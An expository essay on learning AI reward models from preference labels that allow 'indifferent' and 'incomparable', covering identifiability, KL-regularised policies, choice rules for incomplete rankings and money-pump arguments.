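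With one objective, the leads cannot differ, so the square root is always zero. If we also remove the "incomparable" label by letting $\beta$ go to minus infinity, the model reduces to Davidson's tie model with $\nu=e^{\alpha}$. Also removing "indifferent" in the same way leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Let candour and kindness be the two objectives, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$. For A and B, the leads are 2 and −2. The two "better" labels both score 0, "indifferent" scores 0.5, and "incomparable" scores $0.5\times\sqrt{8}\approx1.41$. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore

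$$\frac{e^{1.41}}{1+1+e^{0.5}+e^{1.41}}\approx\frac{4.11}{7.76}\approx53\%.$$

| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| A and B | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
| A+ and B | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |
| Two identical responses | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

"Incomparable" is the most likely label for responses A and B, and it is still the most likely when A is replaced by an improved version, A+. The most likely label for two identical responses is "indifferent", and for A+ and A it is "first is better".

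The labels are quite noisy with these parameters. The model gives a 43% chance that the annotator names a winner between two identical responses. Multiplying all the utilities by 5 makes most answers less noisy. The probability of "incomparable" is then 99.7% for A and B and 89% for A+ and B, and A+ beats A 98% of the time. More reliable answers about identical responses would require a larger $\alpha$.

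### Are the label probabilities a well-defined target?

If the model correctly describes how annotators choose labels, then with unlimited data the training loss is lowest when the fitted label probabilities match the real ones. Different utilities may achieve this lowest loss, but they all give the same label probabilities for the pairs in the data.

This loss is harder to minimize than the Bradley–Terry loss. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so moving downhill leads to the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with two or more objectives can both meet their requirements and have a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every label. To see why, consider pairs where the first response leads by $x$ on some objectives and trails by $x$ on the rest, and let $x$ range from very negative to very positive.

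1. "Incomparable" must be the most probable of the four labels at both ends, so its probability stays above one quarter there and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability everywhere, including at $x=0$.
2. "Indifferent" must be more probable than "incomparable" at $x=0$ and less probable at both ends. If its probability levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would require it to be at least as high there as at $x=0$, which is impossible. So it must fall to zero at both ends.
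3. The two "better" labels must share the remaining probability at each end. "Incomparable" has less than half of the total, and neither "better" label can exceed it, so both must stay above zero. Their curves are then flat too, by the reasoning in step 1.
4. If three of the probabilities never change, the fourth can't either. "Indifferent" would have to be zero everywhere, including at $x=0$, where it should be the most probable label.

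Incomparable pairs are difficult to learn from because an "incomparable" label on A and B shows that the objectives conflict, but not which response is better on which objective. Training can score A higher on the first objective and B higher on the second, or the reverse, and the loss is higher between these two solutions.

This result is less of an obstacle for language models, because training a neural network is already a non-convex problem, even with the Bradley–Terry loss. The theorem mainly rules out a guarantee that simpler reward models have.

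Drago and colleagues also bound how far the fitted label probabilities can be from the true ones. They assume that each utility is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. If training finds the best fit to $N$ comparisons, the error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is with probability at least $1-p$ no more than roughly

$$R\Lambda\, d^{3/2}k\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{N}},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the parameters and $\Lambda$ limits how much the features of two responses can differ. The full bound also has constants and logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons would halve it.

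If training stops at a local minimum, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more data. This term is proportional to how often the annotator reports incomparability, so the guarantee is weaker when the data contains more of the labels that make the model useful. With two objectives, Drago and colleagues can avoid this term by splitting the problem into a finite number of convex problems and taking the best solution. They leave open how to do this efficiently for three objectives.

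### Are the rewards well defined?

Two sets of rewards can give exactly the same label probabilities, so matching the labels may not be enough to recover the objectives. Drago and colleagues describe all the sets that give the same probabilities. The probabilities always determine the sum of each response's utilities, up to a constant added to every response. With two objectives, they also determine the individual utilities, up to the order of the objectives and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives generally fit equally well, even if that scale is known.

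We can't tell from the labels which objective is candour and which is kindness, but this ambiguity in order is harmless. The ambiguity in scale matters more. The label probabilities depend on $\gamma$ times the conflict, so we can halve the conflict and double $\gamma$ without changing any prediction.

| Response | Utilities with $\gamma=0.5$ | Utilities with $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) |
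| A+ | (4, 2) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| B | (1, 3) | (1.5, 2.5) |

Each label in the earlier table has the same probability under both columns. In the first column, A+ and B are incomparable because A+ is better on candour and B is better on kindness. In the second column, A+ is better than B because it is better on one objective and equal on the other. A developer could therefore predict the annotator's labels perfectly and still be wrong about which pairs her utilities leave unranked.

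An additional requirement rules out the second column. Drago and colleagues call a model dominance compliant if, whenever one response is at least as good on every objective and better on one, a "better" label is more probable than "incomparable". With two objectives, this holds when $\gamma$ is below about 0.71. Any smaller positive value is still allowed.

A developer could settle it by convention, fixing $\gamma$ at that limit of $1/\sqrt2$. If $\beta$ is 0, one response then leads on both learned objectives exactly when "better" is a more probable label than "incomparable". The learned utilities would describe which label the annotator is more likely to use, which the data can determine, but they might not match the qualities she has in mind.

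With three objectives, fixing $\gamma$ does not help. Suppose each response has scores for candour, kindness and brevity. We can replace these with new scores by subtracting each old score from twice the response's average score.

Suppose the first response leads by 3 on candour and is level on the other two qualities, so it is clearly better. After the replacement, its leads are −1, 2 and 2, so the two responses are incomparable. The total lead is 3 in both cases and the leads are equally spread out, so all four labels keep their probabilities.

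Even these limited guarantees require comparisons with at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct feature differences, where $k$ is the number of features. That is 325 for 25 features and about 8.4 million for 4,096. The comparisons must also include two pairs whose differences point in the same direction but differ in size, because otherwise it is impossible to distinguish a general tendency to answer "incomparable" from real conflict.

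### Is the policy well defined?

A developer with several rewards can give them weights that add up to 1 and train a policy on the weighted total. Different weights lead to different policies. Drago and colleagues ask whether policies trained on the learned rewards are also undominated under the annotator's true utilities. Their guarantees assume that the fitted model predicts her labels exactly and doesn't exaggerate the conflict.

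- With equal weights, training on the learned rewards and on the true ones leads to the same best policies, for any number of objectives.
- With weights close enough to equal, the resulting policy is undominated under the true utilities.
- With two objectives, every policy found by varying the weights is also optimal for some weighting of the true utilities.
- With three objectives and very unequal weights, the policy is only approximately undominated. In the worst case, another policy could be better on every objective, but not by more than a quarter of the widest range of any objective.

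The policies found may cover only some of the possible trade-offs. In the example where the learned conflict is half its true size, putting all the weight on the first learned objective gives candour a true weight of 0.75 and kindness 0.25, so the developer would never find the policy that is best for candour alone. These results also don't determine which undominated policy to choose.

Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in a five-by-five grid where an agent moves for 20 steps. The objectives are to reach the bottom-right cell, to reach the top row and, in the three-objective version, to avoid obstacles. A simulated expert that followed the model exactly labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories in each of ten runs, and the researchers gave the learner the true value of $\gamma$.

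With two objectives, the learner recovered the reward for the bottom-right cell almost exactly and the general pattern of the other. With three, it mixed the objectives. Part of the penalty for approaching obstacles appeared in the other two rewards, and the reward for the top row also favoured the bottom-right cell. The identifiability theorem predicts this, but the experiment does not test whether the model describes people.

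### Does the model contain a complete ranking after all?

The scores for the two "better" labels depend only on the total of the leads. If we look only at cases where the annotator names a winner, the chance that she names the first response is

$$\frac{e^{h_{\text{first}}}}{e^{h_{\text{first}}}+e^{h_{\text{second}}}}=\sigma\!\left(\sum_i\delta_i\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with total utility as the reward. In the example, A+ wins 88% of the decided comparisons with B, the same share as against A. So the model does contain a complete ranking, which is that of the annotator who adds up points.

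The other labels are still useful alongside the ranking. The model still predicts that "incomparable" is the most likely answer for A+ and B, which we could not infer from the total alone. If the annotator almost never names a winner when qualities conflict, the ranking has little effect on her labels for those pairs. But it has a large effect on training if the developer optimises the total.

The total can also outweigh a conflict between the two qualities. If the first response leads by 6 points on candour and trails by 1 on kindness, "first is better" has a probability of 47% and "incomparable" 46%. An annotator who requires the better response to do at least as well on both qualities would call this pair incomparable.

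This ranking comes from how Drago and colleagues define the scores, not from their requirements. We could instead score a "better" label by the response's smallest lead on any objective, or by zero if it trails on one. This would still give the required results in the extreme cases, but it would make the two "better" labels equally likely whenever the objectives conflict. A complete ranking learned with the original model therefore depends partly on an assumption about how people pick winners in hard cases.

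### Assumptions that need testing

Drago and colleagues assume that the developer knows the number of objectives and tells the annotator what they are. This assumption is reasonable for speed and safety in driving, but harder to justify for chatbot responses, where people also disagree about length, complexity and what an unclear request meant. Finding the smallest number of utilities that represents a given finite ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A developer could instead train models with different numbers of utilities and keep the model that best predicts labels left out of training.

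*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that its model works well when it has at least as many utilities as the person has criteria, which favors choosing a generous number. In the four-label model, though, going from two objectives to three makes the individual rewards much harder to identify.

The model also assumes that "incomparable" means objectives conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may give this answer because a request is ambiguous or information is missing, but set those cases aside. The parameter $\beta$ can account for confusion that is equally common for all pairs. If confusion is more common for some subjects, such as drug doses, the trained model may represent it as a conflict between objectives that doesn't exist.

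Psychological research partly supports the assumption. Drago and colleagues cite Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often as the conflict between options grows. They also cite Ravi Dhar, who found in 1997 that people do the same when options are similarly attractive. An annotator might therefore press "incomparable" for two responses that are nearly equal, and the model's inference from that label would be wrong.

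The experiments in these papers test the four-label model and the two-utility method of Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon on simulated people who follow the assumed rules, not on human labels or a language model. A useful test would give annotators all four labels, include improved versions of both responses, and check whether the model predicts new answers better than a tie model with one reward.

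Asking annotators about each quality separately would avoid some of the difficulty. If they say which response is more candid and which is kinder, the developer knows what each reward represents and doesn't have to infer it from "incomparable" labels. This takes more work from annotators, and it covers only the qualities the developer thought to ask about.

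## Arguments about what to optimise when the ranking has gaps

Suppose a developer knows the indecisive annotator's preferences exactly, including which pairs she cannot rank. The language model still has to send the writer a response, and the annotator's preferences rule out some ways of responding without determining which of the rest to choose.

### Optimal and undominated options

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. He therefore distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from an undominated one, which has no available option better than it.

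Both standards pick out the same options when the ranking is complete, but they can differ when it has gaps. The responses are still A = (3, 1), A+ = (4, 2) and B = (1, 3), with candour first and kindness second. If only A and B are available, the indecisive annotator has no optimal option, but both are undominated. If A+ is added, A becomes dominated, and there is still no optimal option because she can't rank A+ against B.

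A developer who insisted on an optimal response would have nothing to send, but an undominated response always exists when the menu is finite and the preferences are a preorder. Gaps therefore don't make rational choice impossible. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) similarly suggest that the judgments in the small-improvement test threaten rational choice only if the ranking is complete.

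The same standards apply to policies. A policy gives each possible response a probability, as a language model does when it samples answers. Suppose a policy sends A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Its average scores are $1+2p$ for candour and $3-2p$ for kindness. The annotator who adds up points gives every such policy a total of 4, and so is indifferent between them. The indecisive annotator can't rank any two of them, because more candour always means less kindness.

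A small improvement shows how these two situations differ. If the policy with $p=0.5$ gains 0.1 points of candour, it averages (2.1, 2). The annotator who adds up points now prefers it to every other mixture of A and B. The indecisive annotator prefers it only to mixtures with $p$ between 0.50 and 0.55, and all the others remain acceptable to her.

### From one policy to an interval

Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from a reference model, typically the model they started with. They choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

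$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the new probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as $\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

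Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by

$$e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\lambda}.$$

If A and B have equal rewards, this factor is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model, so the two responses need not be equally likely. If the reference model produces A nine times as often as B, so does the trained model.

Let the reward be $w$ times candour plus $1-w$ times kindness, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The difference between A and B is then $4w-2$. With $\lambda=1$, the factor is $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ if only kindness counts and $e^{2}\approx7.4$ if only candour counts. If the reference model sends A and B equally often, the trained model could send A anywhere from 12% to 88% of the time, depending on $w$. The factor ranges from 0.37 to 20 for A+ against B, but is 2.7 at every weight for A+ against A.

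The table shows the resulting policies when the reference model sends all three responses equally often.

| Weight on candour | A | A+ | B | Average candour | Average kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 1.91 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% | 3.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% | 3.64 | 1.78 |

The penalty leaves A with some probability, even though A+ is better. If staying close to the reference model counts as a third goal, none of these policies is dominated. Each is the only policy that maximises its objective, so no other policy can match it on both scores and stay as close to the reference.

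The ends of the interval depend on choices that the annotator's preferences don't determine. Halving $\lambda$ widens the interval for A against B to between 0.02 and 55. Doubling every kindness score preserves all her comparisons but moves the lower end from 0.14 to 0.02. But rescaling does not change where the interval lies relative to 1. The interval is the single point 1 when two responses are equally good, and it extends to both sides of 1 when they are incomparable.

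The reward model that learned from one strict label and two ties also falls within this range. Its weights of 0.57 for candour and 0.95 for kindness correspond to $w=0.375$, up to an overall scale that has the same effect as changing $\lambda$. The annotator can't offer a policy she considers better, but she could still object that she never chose that weight.

### Ways of choosing within the interval

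The simplest approach is to fix one completion, for instance by setting $w=0.5$. Training then has a single target, existing software works unchanged, and the developer can publish the weight so that users know what to expect. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) traces gaps to people who regard several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide, and on that view any of them is defensible. But fixing one completion gives every user the same exchange rate, including those who would have chosen a very different one.

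Averaging the rewards over completions produces another completion, even though averaging seems fairer. If all weights are equally likely, the average reward is the reward at $w=0.5$. When only A+ and B are available and equally likely in the reference model, optimising the average reward gives A+ 73% of the time, while averaging the policies gives it 68% of the time. The average policy behaves as if it drew a new weight for each conversation, so every reasonable weight has some influence, but the answer depends partly on luck. Treating all weights as equally likely is also not neutral, because doubling the kindness scores breaks the tie between A and B at $w=0.5$ in B's favour.

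A rule can also use completions to narrow the options without averaging over them. Caspar Hare's rule, "prospectism", permits the options that have the highest expected utility under at least one completion. Among the earlier responses scoring (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2), one of the first two scores at least 3 at every weight, while the third always scores 2. Hare's rule therefore excludes the third, even though it is undominated. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) proposes a refinement that uses the whole set of coherent completions, and argues that it avoids a "weak" money pump that Martin Peterson raised against Hare's version.

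Bewley's approach keeps the default unless every utility favours a change. With the reference model as the default, a new policy must average at least as high on both qualities. The reference model in the table averages 2.67 for candour and 2 for kindness, so the policies for $w=0$ and $w=1$ fail, and only those for weights between about 0.28 and 0.50 pass.

The rule has to apply to whole policies. If we applied it to pairs of responses, it would leave the odds of A against B and of A+ against B unchanged. The odds of A+ against A would then stay unchanged too, even though the annotator clearly prefers A+.

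The best argument for Bewley's rule is that training cannot make the model worse by any standard the annotator accepts. People often act in a similar way. Mandler's *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004) explains attachment to the status quo by fixed but incomplete preferences, rather than ones that change with what a person owns. *Choices without preferences* (2025) applies a similar analysis to other apparent anomalies, including the sunk cost effect. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* suggests that keeping the status quo is a reasonable rule of thumb when options are incommensurate.

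But a person usually has some reason for her starting position, while a reference model's habits may come from accidents of its training data. If the reference model always sent B, no other mixture of the three responses would pass, because none of the others averages 3 points for kindness.

The rule can also miss improvements if the developer applies it separately to different kinds of request. Let B+ = (2, 4), as before. Suppose the default is B for half of all requests and A for the other half, and the model could switch to A+ in the first half and B+ in the second. The first switch loses a point of kindness and the second loses a point of candour, so the rule blocks both. Together they would raise the average from (2, 2) to (3, 3). With a fixed weight of 0.5, both switches would count as improvements, which is an advantage of choosing one completion and using it everywhere.

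Training a family of policies, one for each weight, postpones the decision until someone knows more about the user. It need not require many training runs. If $\pi_1$ is the best policy for candour alone and $\pi_0$ the best for kindness alone, the exponential formula gives

$$\pi_w(y)\propto\pi_1(y)^{w}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-w}.$$

Two trained models therefore determine all the policies between them. This is exact for the probabilities of whole responses but only approximate if the system combines the two models' probabilities word by word. Running two models takes more compute, and someone must still set $w$. The policies are also limited by the quality of the two rewards, and rewards learned from "incomparable" labels may miss the extremes.

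The system can also return the choice to the user, by sending both drafts or by asking whether the manuscript is about to go to publishers. This works well when the user can rank the options but the annotator couldn't, or when one missing fact would settle the matter. But it takes up the user's time, and the user may be just as unable to choose, as some of the gift-card participants were. An agent that takes hundreds of steps can't stop to ask at each one. The width of the interval gives some guidance about when to ask, since a factor that could be anywhere from 0.14 to 7.4 justifies a question more easily than one between 0.9 and 1.1.

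### The money-pump objection

A familiar argument is that preferences with gaps are irrational because they leave people open to losses, as when the indecisive annotator swaps A+ for B and then B for A.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that this sequence doesn't settle the question. The person doesn't have to make the second swap, so someone trying to exploit her may end up only trading B for A+. A cautious person can also see the danger and refuse the first swap. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this kind of caution, meaning that a person should not move to a position that might leave her with something worse than what she can take now if it can't lead to anything better.

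He then constructs a sequence in which caution itself causes the loss. We can build it from five responses. Let A++ = (5, 2), which is better than A+, which is better than A. The annotator also prefers B+ to B, and cannot rank any of the first three against either of these two. She starts with A++ and knows what is coming:

1. She can take A+ and stop, or continue.
2. She can take A and stop, or continue.
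3. She can take B+ and stop, or continue.
4. She chooses between A++ and B.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from step 4, where the agent might choose either response. If she continues at step 3, she could therefore end up with B, which is worse than B+, and could not get anything better. Being cautious, she takes B+. At step 2 she is effectively choosing between A and B+, so again she might choose either. If she continues at step 1, she could end up with A, which is worse than A+, and could not get anything better, so she takes A+. She gives up A++ for A+, although she could have kept A++ by refusing every offer.

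This argument is stronger than the two-swap version because each step follows from a rule, but it still needs several assumptions. The most disputed is that a choice should depend only on what the person can still get, not on what she turned down earlier. Gustafsson also assumes that insensitivity to small changes is symmetrical: if a worsened A remains incomparable with B, some worsened B remains incomparable with A. The annotator's two scores have this symmetry.

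The outcome also matters for transitivity. In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argued that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational people may have incomplete preferences. His book first argues for completeness, then uses it to defend transitivity.

### Letting the past count

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, replies by separating a person's judgments about what is better for her from the choices she makes. The judgments can be transitive and have gaps, while the choices are complete but intransitive. Suppose the annotator keeps whatever she has unless she is offered something better. If she has B, she refuses A+, and if she has A, she refuses B but accepts A+. These choices form a cycle if they are read as a ranking, but they never lead to a loss, because she gives up a response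 only for a better one. In the four-step sequence she refuses every offer and keeps A++.

Others let past choices constrain later ones. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects to money-pump arguments that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. It argues that these arguments depend on a assumption that is probably false, which is that such agents won't follow the simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down.

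An agent with this policy can swap A+ for B but will then refuse A. In the four-step sequence, if it turned down B+ at step 3, it will choose A++ over B at step 4. If it turned down A+ at step 1, it will not take A at step 2. If it continues, it can therefore end only with A++ or B+, neither of which is worse than A++, so caution is no longer a reason to take A+.

Gustafsson answers both kinds of reply. At step 4, B+ is no longer available, so the fact that the agent could have had it should not affect the choice. The agent does not prefer A++ to B, and it is hard to see why choosing B would be irrational. If it is not irrational, the agent cannot rely on reason alone to avoid choosing B.

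This is a serious objection to the claim that rationality *requires* people to honour their past choices. It matters less to a developer, who wants to know whether a system can have gaps in its ranking and still avoid losses. The developer can build in the rule and test whether the system follows it, without having to show that breaking it would be irrational.

Another worry is that such an agent ends up with complete preferences anyway. Once it has swapped A+ for B and refuses A, it acts as if B were better than A. But if it had started with B and swapped it for A, it would have treated the pair differently. Its choices gradually fill the gaps in its ranking, in a way that depends on the order of the offers.

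The policy is hard to follow in practice because the system has to remember which options it has turned down, perhaps over many turns or in an earlier conversation. A reward model that scores each response by its text alone can't supply this record. But a single answer to a single request involves no sequence of trades, so the money-pump argument gives a developer little reason to close the gap in that case. The argument matters more for agents that revise drafts repeatedly or spend a budget over many steps.

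### Does acting complete the ranking?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, rejects the idea that developers should always look for the right scalar reward. It argues that a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values, so learning rewards from people suits only narrow tasks where they are willing to trade their values off against one another. The paper also denies that rational agents must have globally coherent preferences and maximise expected utility. It suggests representing gaps in a ranking with utilities made up of several numbers or of intervals.

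The obvious defence of scalar rewards is that a deployed system has to act even when the annotators couldn't decide. A developer who refuses to set an exchange rate still ships a model that sends A with some definite probability for each request, and it would be more honest to choose that behaviour openly. The formula gives this defence some support. If the reference model and a given policy both give every response a nonzero probability, then for any $\lambda$ there are rewards that produce that policy exactly.

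Sen's point about unavoidable choices supports the opposite conclusion. People can act before they have finished judging, and acting doesn't complete the judgment. If a model sends A 60% of the time, that doesn't show that A is better. Some sensible rules for acting also don't correspond to any fixed ranking of the responses. For example, a system that keeps its default unless the alternative is ranked higher may stay with B when offered A+, stay with A when offered B, and move from A to A+. Assigning each response a single reward can't produce all three choices.

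A defender can represent the behaviour by letting the reward depend on the default or on earlier offers as well as the response. But the reward would then describe how the system acts, without implying that annotators rank A+ and B, and a developer could no longer learn it from isolated comparisons of responses.

Each side is right about a different use of a reward. Giving each response a single number can work well for carrying out a decision about how to weigh candour against kindness. But those numbers are an incomplete record of what annotators prefer, because they leave out the gaps in the ranking. People who confuse the two uses can mistake a trade-off that nobody chose for a finding about human preferences.

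Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target. They would align an assistant with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. In the manuscript case, those people might agree that someone giving feedback should value candour at least as much as kindness. The weight $w$ would then lie between 0.5 and 1, and the factor for A against B would lie between 1 and 7.4 instead of between 0.14 and 7.4. The developer can state the reason for this narrower interval, and others can challenge it. The agreement still leaves a range of values, and the people negotiating may be no more able than the annotator to settle on an exact rate.
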